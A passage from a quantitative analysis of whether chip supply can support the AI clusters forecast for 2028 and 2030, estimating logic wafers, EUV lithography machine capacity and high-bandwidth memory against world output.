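Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. Patel's 55,000 wafers and Nvidia's 400,000 Rubins give 7.3 per wafer. The two estimates aren't independent, because Chiam and colleagues published theirs at SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, but their similarity suggests that Patel didn't misspeak when he said 55,000.

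The number of Rubins in a gigawatt is also uncertain. Nvidia's figure of 400,000 depends on its MaxLPS feature, which the company says lets a data center fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Without that gain, a gigawatt would hold about 286,000 Rubins at 3.5 kW each, and Patel's 55,000 wafers would yield 5.2 Rubins apiece rather than 7.3. Chiam and colleagues' figure of 6.4 Rubins per wafer falls between the two and would mean about 2.8 kW per Rubin.

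This affects the count reading most. A cluster of 100 million H100e needs about 25 million Rubins, which would need 62 GW at Nvidia's density and take 3.8 million logic wafers at Patel's rate. At the lower density, they would need 87 GW and take 5.3 million wafers. Their main dies alone would take only 1.4 million wafers at 35 good dies per wafer, about half as many as 100 million H100s would take.

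### Why computing per wafer has risen

If every wafer supplies 35 good dies, computing per wafer rises by the same factor as computing per die. The table divides each accelerator's speed among its logic dies and counts only those dies.

| Accelerator | Process | Transistors per die | 16-bit speed per die (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit H100e per wafer | 8-bit H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm family | 80 billion | 989 | 35 | 35 |
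| GB200 | 5 nm family | 104 billion | 1,250 | 44 | 44 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 168 billion | 2,000 | 71 | 155 |

Blackwell brought only a small gain per logic die. A GB200 has two large logic dies, each just 26% faster than an H100's. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* confirms that both generations use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, which belong to the 5 nm family. The newer process couldn't fit many more transistors into the same area, which Readly gives as Nvidia's reason for joining two dies. Situational Awareness describes B100s as "effectively two H100s stapled together", which is about right for wafer use.

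With Blackwell, 10 million H100e would take about 226,000 logic wafers, compared with 286,000 for H100s. This assumes equal yields. Epoch AI models a somewhat lower packaging yield for Blackwell, which uses a newer and more complex version of CoWoS, so the true saving is probably a little smaller.

Rubin gains more because it moves to 3 nm. On 16-bit arithmetic, all three accelerators deliver about 12 TFLOP/s for every billion transistors, so nearly all of the improvement since the H100 has come from fitting more transistors on the wafer. A Rubin die has 2.1 times as many as an H100 die and runs 2.0 times as fast. (Rubin's total of 336 billion may include its chiplets, in which case the main dies have slightly fewer.)

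On 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin also gets twice as much speed from each transistor. Multiplying the two gains gives the 4.4-fold increase in the last column. Chu and colleagues report that, from Blackwell to Rubin, Nvidia increased the number of processing units from 160 to 224 and the clock speed from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz. Together, these changes should make the chip 1.75 times as fast, and wider arithmetic units double that gain on 8-bit numbers. The 1.6-fold gain on 16-bit arithmetic is slightly less than the 1.75-fold gain these changes would suggest.

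Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted that Rubin would reach 6,000 TFLOP/s on 16-bit arithmetic, 2.4 times Blackwell's speed, but Nvidia lists 4,000. Dean attributed a factor of 1.7 to the 3 nm process, 1.2 to larger dies and 1.1 to other improvements. The main dies had little room to grow because Blackwell's were already close to the maximum size. Patel also attributes such shortfalls to Nvidia's shift toward smaller number formats. Nvidia optimized the A100 for 16-bit numbers and Hopper, the H100's generation, for 8-bit ones, and now focuses mostly on even smaller formats. Dean expected computing per unit of silicon area to rise 2.5-fold between the H100 and Rubin. It rose about 2.0-fold on 16-bit arithmetic and 4.4-fold on 8-bit.

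Arithmetic speed also doesn't capture everything a newer chip adds. Patel estimates that Blackwell does about 20 times as much work as Hopper when running DeepSeek's and Kimi's models at 100 tokens a second, even though both generations use the same process family. He credits much of this gain to faster links, because a large model runs on many chips at once and loses time whenever data move between them. His estimate is for running finished models, and the advantage in training could be quite different. But to some buyers, a wafer of Blackwells is clearly worth more than 44 H100e.

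### Logic wafers under each reading

The last table applies these rates to the accelerator counts under the count, power and cost readings. The first three rows cover only the main logic dies, at 35 good dies per wafer. The last row uses Patel's 61,000 wafers per gigawatt, with 400,000 Rubins in each gigawatt. As before, the cost columns use $30–50 billion per gigawatt. All entries are in thousands of logic wafers.

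| Accelerator | 2028, by count (10 million H100e) | 2028, by power (10 GW) | 2028, by cost ($300 billion) | 2030, by count (100 million H100e) | 2030, by power (100 GW) | 2030, by cost ($1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 286 | 209 | 125–209 | 2,860 | 2,090 | 417–695 |
| GB200 | 226 | 306 | 183–306 | 2,260 | 3,060 | 611–1,020 |
| Rubin, main dies only | 141 | 229 | 137–229 | 1,410 | 2,290 | 457–762 |
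| Rubin, Patel's rate | 377 | 610 | 366–610 | 3,770 | 6,100 | 1,220–2,030 |

Newer chips save wafers only in the count reading, where replacing H100s with Rubins halves the wafers needed for the main dies, or cuts them by more than three-quarters if the chips are compared on 8-bit arithmetic. A 100 GW cluster needs slightly more wafers with Rubins than with H100s (2.3 million against 2.1 million), but it gets more than twice as much computing from them. Aschenbrenner expected developers to keep using the same power, so he would not have expected Rubin to reduce the cluster's demand for wafers.

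Patel's figure of 6.1 million wafers for 100 GW includes processors and switches, while Aschenbrenner's 2.9 million for 100 million H100s counts only the accelerators, at 35 per wafer. The comparable figure for Rubin accelerators alone is 2.3 million. Patel's 6.1 million is still the better estimate of what TSMC would have to supply, since the cluster can't run without the other chips. For a trillion-dollar cluster, that estimate falls to between 1.2 and 2.0 million wafers.

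## The share of world leading-edge output one cluster would take

Aschenbrenner wrote that about a year of TSMC's output could supply the trillion-dollar cluster. At 35 H100s per wafer, 100 million H100s need 2.86 million logic wafers, which is 75% of what the world's factories shipped at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. A 100 GW cluster of Rubins, including its processors and switches, would take about 160% of those shipments. Factories are growing quickly, so the same cluster might take 56–82% of 2030's output, or a smaller share of each year's output if its owner bought the chips over several years.

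### Which wafers count

The 400,000 logic wafers a month in Situational Awareness include 150,000 at 7 nm. The full 400,000 comes to 4.8 million wafers a year, and 100 million H100s would take 60% of them. The claim of "~100%" holds only if 7 nm is excluded, which lowers the total to 3.0 million and raises the share to 95%.

Leaving out 7 nm capacity is the better choice. The A100 is a 7 nm chip with a little under a third of the H100's speed. If a 7 nm wafer supplied as many A100s as a 5 nm wafer supplies H100s, it would provide a little under a third of the computing power. Counting 7 nm wafers at that rate puts the cluster's share at 80%. Patel thought the industry could fall back on 7 nm factories if computing became scarce enough, but that this was unlikely on a large scale, because older chips fall even further behind when a model runs across many of them.

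The essay's figures are also for capacity, the number of wafers a factory could process when running full, rather than shipments, the finished wafers that customers receive. The two can differ a lot while a factory is starting up. TSMC was still "ramping to" 100,000 wafers a month at 3 nm when Aschenbrenner wrote, so it could not ship the 1.2 million a year he cites in 2024.

Epoch AI uses TSMC's accounts to estimate world wafer shipments. It divides the revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then divides the result by TSMC's share of world output, which it puts at 85–95%. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC's share is 90%, the world total is about 445,000.

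Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million wafers in 2024 (0.79 million at 3 nm and 1.70 million at 5 nm) and 3.83 million in 2025 (1.42 million and 2.41 million). TSMC alone shipped about 2.2 million in 2024, three-quarters of the capacity given in the essay. By the last quarter it was shipping 251,000 a month, so Aschenbrenner's figure of 250,000 was a good estimate of TSMC's monthly output at the end of the year.

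Prices are the weak point in this method. Across Epoch AI's ranges for price and market share, the 2025 total could be 3.3 to 4.6 million wafers, and 100 million H100s could take 63% to 86% of it. SemiAnalysis counts 1.19 million 3 nm wafers from TSMC in 2025, while Epoch AI's method gives 1.28 million. Epoch AI suggests the real average price may have been higher than the fixed $20,000 it assumes.

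The share also depends on which period's wafers are counted. In another analysis, Epoch AI matched the chips made in 2025 with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, because wafers are made before the finished chips. That earlier window contains only 3.2–3.5 million wafers, because output was rising so fast.

| Leading-edge output | Logic wafers a year | Share for 10 million H100s | Share for 100 million H100s |
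|---|---|---|---|
| Essay's TSMC capacity, 5 nm only | 1.8 million | 16% | 159% |
| Essay's TSMC capacity, 3 and 5 nm | 3.0 million | 9.5% | 95% |
| Essay's TSMC capacity, 3, 5 and 7 nm | 4.8 million | 6% | 60% |
| World shipments in 2024, 3 and 5 nm | 2.5 million | 11% | 114% |
| World shipments in 2025, 3 and 5 nm | 3.83 million | 7.5% | 75% |
| World capacity in 2025, 7 nm and below | 11.8 million | 2.4% | 24% |

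The last row comes from SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, which put world capacity for 7 nm and below at 982,000 wafers a month. This is about three times Epoch AI's total, and TSMC's 7 nm lines account for only a small part of the difference. The rest presumably includes capacity at Intel, Samsung and Chinese chipmakers, as well as capacity that was idle or still starting up.

SEMI's total is hard to reconcile with a 90% share for TSMC, but revenue data support Epoch AI's figure. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calculates that TSMC earned about $62 billion from its 3 and 5 nm processes in 2025, over 17 times the most Intel could have earned from comparable processes. The 3.83 million figure is more useful to someone trying to buy accelerators.

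### Each cluster as a share of 2025 output

The next table shows the wafers each cluster would need as a share of the 3.83 million shipped in 2025. The cost columns are again based on $300 billion for the 2028 cluster and $1 trillion for the 2030 one, at $30–50 billion per gigawatt.

| Wafers counted | 2028, by count | 2028, by power | 2028, by cost | 2030, by count | 2030, by power | 2030, by cost |
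|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 35 per wafer | 7.5% | 5.5% | 3–5% | 75% | 55% | 11–18% |
| Rubins, main dies only | 4% | 6% | 4–6% | 37% | 60% | 12–20% |
| Rubins, Patel's rate | 10% | 16% | 10–16% | 98% | 159% | 32–53% |
| Rubins, 3 nm wafers as a share of 3 nm output | 24% | 39% | 23–39% | 239% | 387% | 77–129% |

The 2028 cluster's share looks manageable. Sized by count or power, the cluster would take 5.5–7.5% of the world's 2025 leading-edge output if built from H100s, and 10–16% if built from Rubins at Patel's rate. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 10% of that output, so this one cluster would need roughly as many wafers as all their chips did in 2025.

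At $50 billion per gigawatt, a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 would have 20 GW of capacity and take 32% of the world's 2025 leading-edge output. A 100 GW cluster would cost $5 trillion at the same price and take 160%. The size of the budget therefore affects the share more than any uncertainty about yields or wafer prices.

The last row is much higher because Rubin needs mostly 3 nm wafers, which made up only 37% of the 2025 total. A 10 GW cluster would have taken 39% of that year's 3 nm output. A 100 GW cluster would have taken almost four years of 3 nm output at the 2025 rate, but only a quarter of one year's 5 nm output. The supply of 3 nm wafers would therefore have run out long before the supply of leading-edge wafers as a whole.

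### The output to expect in 2028 and 2030

TSMC is expanding fastest at the processes that new accelerators use. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reports that TSMC told suppliers to expect 3 nm capacity to rise from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 a year later and 210,000 by mid-2027. Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's shipments in late 2025 implies 133,000 wafers a month, close to the starting figure, so the 3 nm lines must have been running full. Chiam and colleagues expected them to exceed 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some steps to other factories.

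TrendForce reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory will start 3 nm production in the second half of 2027 and its second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports another in Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028. But TSMC is also converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, so part of the growth in 3 nm output reduces 5 nm output.

Capacity for the 2 nm process, which TSMC began using for mass production in late 2025, is harder to project. 정 gives 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027. Two weeks later, 董 reported in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* that TSMC had raised its target for the end of 2026 to 120,000. A TSMC executive has said that 2 nm capacity will grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. At that rate, 120,000 wafers a month would grow to almost 350,000 by 2028, but SemiWiki cites industry estimates of only about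 200,000.

These figures may be compatible. If the 70% refers to growth in each year's average capacity, the starting point should be the 2026 average. A steady rise from almost nothing to 120,000 during 2026 gives an average of 60,000, and 70% annual growth would bring that to about 173,000 in 2028, so 200,000 is the safer figure.

The calculations below use two paths for world output:

- On the slow path, shipments grow 14% a year from 3.83 million in 2025. This is SEMI's forecast growth rate for world capacity at 7 nm and below.
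- On the fast path, TSMC has 200,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, 210,000 at 3 nm and 150,000 at 5 nm in 2028, all running full, and makes 90% of the world's total. Output then grows 20% a year. The 5 nm figure is an assumption, about 40,000 a month below TSMC's shipments in late 2025 to allow for conversions.

| World output at 5 nm and below | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 5.7 million | 6.5 million | 7.4 million |
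| Fast path | 7.5 million | 9.0 million | 10.8 million |

The fast path fits TSMC's announced plans better than the slow path does. TSMC alone would reach about 470,000 wafers a month across the three processes by mid-2027, which is more than the slow path allows for the whole world that year. With 350,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, world output in 2028 would be 9.5 million wafers. SEMI forecasts more than that for 2 nm and below, over 500,000 wafers a month in 2028 across all manufacturers.

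The 2030 figures are much less certain than the 2028 ones. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to Patel, so TSMC had largely settled its 2028 capacity by the end of 2026. It can still decide how much to build for 2030. Shilov reports that TSMC doubled its usual pace of construction in 2025 and 2026, to nine factory phases a year.

At Patel's rate of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, the clusters would take these shares of a single year's output:

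| Cluster | Logic wafers | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, by count | 377,000 | 7% | 5% |
| 2028, by power | 610,000 | 11% | 8% |
| 2028, by cost | 366,000–610,000 | 6–11% | 5–8% |
| 2030, by count | 3.77 million | 51% | 35% |
| 2030, by power | 6.1 million | 82% | 56% |
| 2030, by cost | 1.22–2.03 million | 16–27% | 11–19% |

These shares assume that accelerators will use as many wafers per gigawatt in 2030 as Rubin does. Chips made at 2 nm should provide more computing per wafer, which would lower the share in the count reading but not necessarily in the other two.

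### The limit set by lithography machines

Patel expects a different part of the supply chain to set the limit by 2028 or 2029. To print a layer of circuitry, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines for it. Patel counts how many of those machines a gigawatt would occupy:

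- A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin need 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which works out at 591,000 passes a year. Two million passes would occupy 3.4 machines for a year, or 3.5 in Patel's rounding.
- The world has 250–300 machines. ASML adds about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700.

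If it takes 3.5 machines to make a gigawatt of chips a year, 700 machines could supply 200 GW a year. A 100 GW cluster built in one year would occupy half of them, and a trillion-dollar cluster of 20–33 GW would occupy 70–117, or 10–17%.

The method gives a sensible answer for the present. At the same rate, 250–300 machines could support 71–86 GW a year, which would use 4.4–5.2 million logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates 3.83 million for 2025. The real figure should be lower, since the older machines are slower and some of the 250–300 arrived only recently.

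Machines that arrive during 2030 will also add little to that year's output, because ASML takes them apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing them takes many months. Counting only the machines delivered by the end of 2029 lowers the ceiling to 166–180 GW.

Money does not limit the number of machines. Patel values 3.5 of them at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of computing they make possible. ASML depends on highly specialized suppliers, such as Zeiss for the mirrors, and Patel said in March 2026 that neither ASML nor Zeiss had tried to expand quickly.

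That had begun to change by October. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If these increases apply to EUV machines, ASML would make about 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing Patel's end-of-decade figure two years early. Even if production then stayed at 118 a year, the world would have 766–816 machines at the end of 2030, enough for 219–233 GW. With 30% growth every year to 2030, the ceiling would be 252–267 GW.

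ASML now says its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand, and it is looking at ways to add more, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Patel's estimate of machine output therefore looks too low, though his argument that demand would exceed output has held up.

He also left out improvements in the machines to keep the calculation simple. ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would expose wafers faster. If the roughly 430 machines in Patel's forecast for 2026–2030 were 50% faster than he assumes, the ceiling would be about 263 GW. The number of EUV passes per wafer can also change. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's second version of 3 nm uses far fewer EUV layers than its first.

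Demand from outside AI, however, reduces the output available for AI clusters. Patel reached 200 GW by assuming that every EUV machine serves AI, which he said will not happen. SemiAnalysis reports that smartphones still brought in 29% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, down from 46% in 2020. High-performance computing, a broader category than AI, brought in 58%. Memory makers also use EUV machines for ordinary DRAM.

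But AI is pushing other products out of the newest factories. Chiam and colleagues expect it to take 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to 2 nm. AI's share of all leading-edge production will be lower, since the phones will still need wafers. If AI had 70% of EUV capacity in 2030, the EUV machines in Patel's estimate would supply 140 GW of AI chips a year, and a 100 GW cluster would take 71% of a year's supply. With ASML's faster expansion, and production flat after 2028, the cluster would take 61–65%.

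Patel says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would occupy about a quarter of the 700 machines, and a 100 GW cluster built in a year would need about half of them.

### Epoch AI's estimate from 2024

In August 2024, two months after the essays came out, Epoch AI estimated how many chips one training run could use in 2030. Its median was 100 million H100e, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. The median matches the size of Aschenbrenner's cluster, though he extended the growth of past clusters, while Epoch AI started from what factories could produce and estimated how much of it one laboratory might obtain.

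Epoch AI assumed that the world was making 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that output would grow 5–20% a year, for a total of 10–37 million wafers by 2030. Epoch AI expected about 20% of them to go into data-center GPUs, and one laboratory to own 10–40% of those GPUs and use about 80% of its share for training. The GPUs would accumulate over several years, so the estimate doesn't mean that one laboratory could buy 100 million H100e in 2030 alone.

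A rough calculation shows how much the median depends on better chips. If a fifth of 20 million wafers went to GPUs and each of those yielded 35 H100s, the world would have 140 million H100s. A laboratory with a quarter of these would have 35 million, of which 28 million would be available for training. Reaching 100 million H100e would take about 3.6 times as much computing per wafer. Rubin's main dies already provide 2.0 times as much per wafer as the H100's in 16-bit arithmetic and 4.4 times as much in 8-bit.

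Wafer output has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. By its later estimates, shipments rose 53% from 2024 to 2025, although much of that came from the start-up of 3 nm production, and fourth-quarter shipments rose 30%. Even on the slow path, about 35 million wafers would ship from 2024 to 2030, near the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's median would rise if it used these totals and kept its other assumptions.

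Epoch AI also considered a case in which TSMC devoted all its production at 5 nm and below to GPUs until 2030. This would make about ten times as much computing available for a training run, but Epoch AI regarded that as an upper limit because packaging and memory would have to grow just as fast. It estimated that a training run would need about 20 million H100e to stay on trend in 2030, a fifth of what Aschenbrenner projected for the largest cluster.

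### Buying the chips over several years

A buyer can also fill a cluster gradually. The next table spreads the purchases over two years (2029 and 2030) or three (2028 to 2030) and divides the cluster's wafers by world output over the same period. Each cell gives the share for the slow path first, then for the fast path.

| 2030 cluster | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By count, 3.77 million wafers | 51% / 35% | 27% / 19% | 19% / 14% |
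| By power, 6.1 million wafers | 82% / 56% | 44% / 31% | 31% / 22% |
| By cost, at $50 billion per GW, 1.22 million wafers | 16% / 11% | 9% / 6% | 6% / 4% |
| By cost, at $30 billion per GW, 2.03 million wafers | 27% / 19% | 15% / 10% | 10% / 7% |

Over three years, even the 100 GW cluster would take less than a third of world output on either path. TSMC finishes logic wafers about ten weeks before the accelerators go on sale, and installing them takes more time. So a cluster that had to be running early in 2030 would depend mostly on wafers made in 2029 or earlier, when output would be lower.

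If the owner spread out the purchases, the chips from 2028 would be two years old when the cluster was complete, and they would do less computing per gigawatt than newer chips if each generation kept improving. The owner would also need buildings and electricity for them from the start, or would have to leave expensive chips in storage.

At the growth rate in the essays, the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year. A cluster that reaches 100 GW in 2030 would therefore have only about 32 GW a year earlier. The other 68 GW would have to be added in the final year, so the purchase could not be very gradual. At Patel's rate, 68 GW takes 4.2 million logic wafers, or 56% of the year's output on the slow path and 39% on the fast one.

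## How much high-bandwidth memory the cluster would need

Aschenbrenner expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be one of the "huge constraints" as AI grew, but Situational Awareness doesn't give an amount. A cluster of 100 million H100s would need 8 billion GB, about three times what the world's memory makers supplied in 2025. A 100 GW cluster of Rubins would need 11.5 billion GB. The 2028 cluster looks much easier to supply. If it uses Rubins, it would need 0.7–1.2 billion GB, or 16–26% of supply in 2026.

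### HBM per accelerator and per H100e

An H100 has five 16 GB memory stacks, for a total of 80 GB. Ten million H100s therefore hold 800 million GB in 50 million stacks, and 100 million hold 8 billion GB in 500 million stacks. Newer accelerators have eight stacks, each with more memory. Epoch AI lists 192 GB for the B200 and 288 GB for the B300. Rubin also has 288 GB, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026).

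| Accelerator | HBM | GB per H100e, 16-bit (calculated) | GB per H100e, 8-bit (calculated) | Stacks for 100 million 16-bit H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 80 | 80 | 500 million |
| GB200 | 192 GB | 76 | 76 | 316 million |
| GB300 | 288 GB | 114 | 114 | 316 million |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 71 | 33 | 198 million |

When chips are compared on 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's 80 GB is a rough minimum for the memory needed per H100e, since Nvidia has mostly added memory at least as fast as computing power. The GB300 has about 40% more memory per H100e than the H100. Rubin has 11% less than the H100 because it is 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 but has no more memory. On 8-bit arithmetic, 80 GB is far too high to be a minimum, since 100 million H100e of Rubins would need only 3.3 billion GB, or 33 GB per H100e.

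The next table applies these amounts to the accelerator counts under the count, power and cost readings. All entries are in billions of gigabytes.

| Accelerator | 2028, by count | 2028, by power | 2028, by cost | 2030, by count | 2030, by power | 2030, by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35–0.58 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 1.2–1.9 |
| GB200 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.62–1.03 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 2.1–3.4 |
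| GB300 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 0.82–1.36 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 2.7–4.5 |
| Rubin | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.69–1.15 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 2.3–3.8 |

A 100 GW cluster of Rubin GPUs needs twice as much HBM as a 100 GW cluster of H100s. Packaging failures would add a few percent to every figure.

Nvidia may also put less memory on each chip. Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that the company has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve for its Rubin systems. With eight-die stacks and dies of the same capacity, each Rubin would have 192 GB, and a 100 GW cluster would need 7.7 billion GB instead of 11.5 billion.

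The memory capacity of the next version, Rubin Ultra, is even less settled. Nvidia first announced up to 1 TB per GPU, and TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) projected 384 GB. By August, according to 권, Nvidia was testing samples with 192 and 256 GB.

董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK Hynix told investors customers were choosing shorter stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. The company also said that larger dies in the next generation, HBM4E, would make up much of the lost capacity. If each die held 4 GB instead of 3 GB, an eight-high stack would hold 32 GB, 11% less than a twelve-high stack of HBM4. Eight such stacks would provide the 256 GB in one of the samples.

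### World supply in gigabytes

Memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue, let alone gigabytes, so world supply has to be estimated indirectly. One method divides the market's value by the price per gigabyte. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

HBM prices differ by generation. Epoch AI uses $12–15 per GB for HBM2e, an older type. It also estimates that the H200's components cost about $3,480, which gives a rough price for HBM3e, the type in most accelerators of 2025. HBM made up 60% of spending on AI chip components in 2025. If that share holds for the H200, its 141 GB of HBM3e cost about $2,090, or $15 per GB. Prices of $12–15 per GB imply a supply of 1.2–1.5 billion GB in 2024 and 2.3–2.9 billion GB in 2025.

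The other method starts from estimates of memory demand in bits. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. This implies HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.4 billion GB, that year. TrendForce projected that HBM consumption would grow by over 130% in 2025 and 70% in 2026. Working backward at those rates gives 2.6 billion GB for 2025 and 1.1 billion GB for 2024.

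The two methods agree well for 2025. The bit-based figure for 2024 is a little low, perhaps because it covers the HBM used in AI chips, while the market value includes all HBM sold. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks that month, or about 0.1 billion GB if most held 16 GB.

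TrendForce's figures give a lower estimate for 2026 of 3.6 billion GB. It cites a forecast of 40 billion GB for all DRAM that year and itself estimates that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits. Chiam and colleagues' numbers imply almost the same HBM share but total DRAM of nearly 50 billion GB. The calculations below use 4.4 billion GB of HBM, enough for about 15 million Rubins, or 38 GW.

For 2027, TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise to 13%, and SK Hynix forecasts that the volume of DRAM that manufacturers can supply will grow by around 25%. Together, these forecasts imply that HBM supply will grow by about 80%, to 6.5–7.9 billion GB.

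### What the memory makers plan for 2027 and 2028

Much of that supply already has a buyer. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. It said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply.

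Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, is still getting requests for more, and expects shortages to continue in 2028, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Micron's customers have committed to over 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its HBM for that year is under contract, according to 鲍 (2026) in *美光电话会*. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

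These companies profit from a shortage, so they have an interest in telling customers that it will last. But their customers are paying deposits and signing contracts of about five years, which they probably wouldn't do if they expected memory to be plentiful soon.

New factories will take time to add supply. Patel says memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building, then took months to respond when prices recovered. A factory takes about two years to build, so he expected no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix's newest plant, M15X, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). The company is speeding up construction of its next factories but will install equipment only as demand requires. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second,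 with most of the increase going to buildings.

A 2028 cluster would therefore depend on memory from factories that exist or are under construction. The cluster's owner would have an advantage if it or its chip supplier already had a long-term contract for memory. SK Hynix's 14 contract customers include the major cloud companies.

### Each cluster's share of HBM supply

No maker has given an HBM volume for 2028 or 2030, so both cases here extrapolate from 2027. The low case starts from 6.5 billion GB and grows 15% a year, the rate needed to double in five years, as SK Hynix plans to do with its memory capacity. This gives 7.5 billion GB in 2028 and 9.9 billion in 2030. The high case starts from 7.9 billion GB and grows 40% a year, the rate SK Hynix forecasts for the AI data-center market through 2030. This gives 11.1 billion GB in 2028 and 21.7 billion in 2030.

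| Cluster | HBM (billion GB) | Share of 2025 supply | Share of 2026 supply | Share in the cluster's year, low case | Share in the cluster's year, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100s | 0.80 | 31% | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| 2028 Rubins, by count | 0.71 | 27% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| 2028 Rubins, by power | 1.15 | 44% | 26% | 15% | 10% |
| 2028 Rubins, by cost | 0.69–1.15 | 27–44% | 16–26% | 9–15% | 6–10% |
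| 100 million H100s | 8.0 | 308% | 182% | 81% | 37% |
| 2030 Rubins, by count | 7.1 | 274% | 162% | 72% | 33% |
| 2030 Rubins, by power | 11.5 | 443% | 262% | 117% | 53% |
| 2030 Rubins, by cost | 2.3–3.8 | 89–148% | 52–87% | 23–39% | 11–18% |

The 2028 cluster would need a very large but not impossible amount of HBM. A 100 GW cluster in 2030 would need more than all the HBM made that year in the low case, and more than half of it even in the high case. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys only 20 GW, which would need 2.3 billion GB of HBM, slightly less than the world supplied in 2025.

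The gap between the two cases is wide because small differences in growth compound over three years. The low case may be too cautious, since it assumes that memory makers stop shifting DRAM wafers to HBM after 2027, while Micron expects HBM demand to keep outgrowing demand for ordinary DRAM until 2028. But Samsung says that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, will have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, so it will be harder to get as many gigabytes from each wafer.

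### From gigabytes to DRAM wafers

HBM is made in the same kind of factories as the standard DRAM in phones and PCs, but a wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of it. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as standard DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4.

Much of the extra silicon is there for speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an HBM3E stack has over a thousand wires running to the accelerator. Each die needs space for this connection, including the vertical links that pass through the die to the rest of the stack, and that space can't store data.

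Stacking also wastes dies, because one bad die or connection can ruin a stack. For example, if each die had a 98% chance of surviving the process, 85% of eight-high stacks would work but only 78% of twelve-high ones.

TrendForce's estimates support a ratio of about three. It expects HBM to take 22% of the wafers that the three largest makers put into DRAM production by the end of 2026 and to supply 9% of the bits, which leaves ordinary DRAM with 78% of the wafers and 91% of the bits. On those figures, HBM needs 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's figures for 2025 give a ratio of 2.5.

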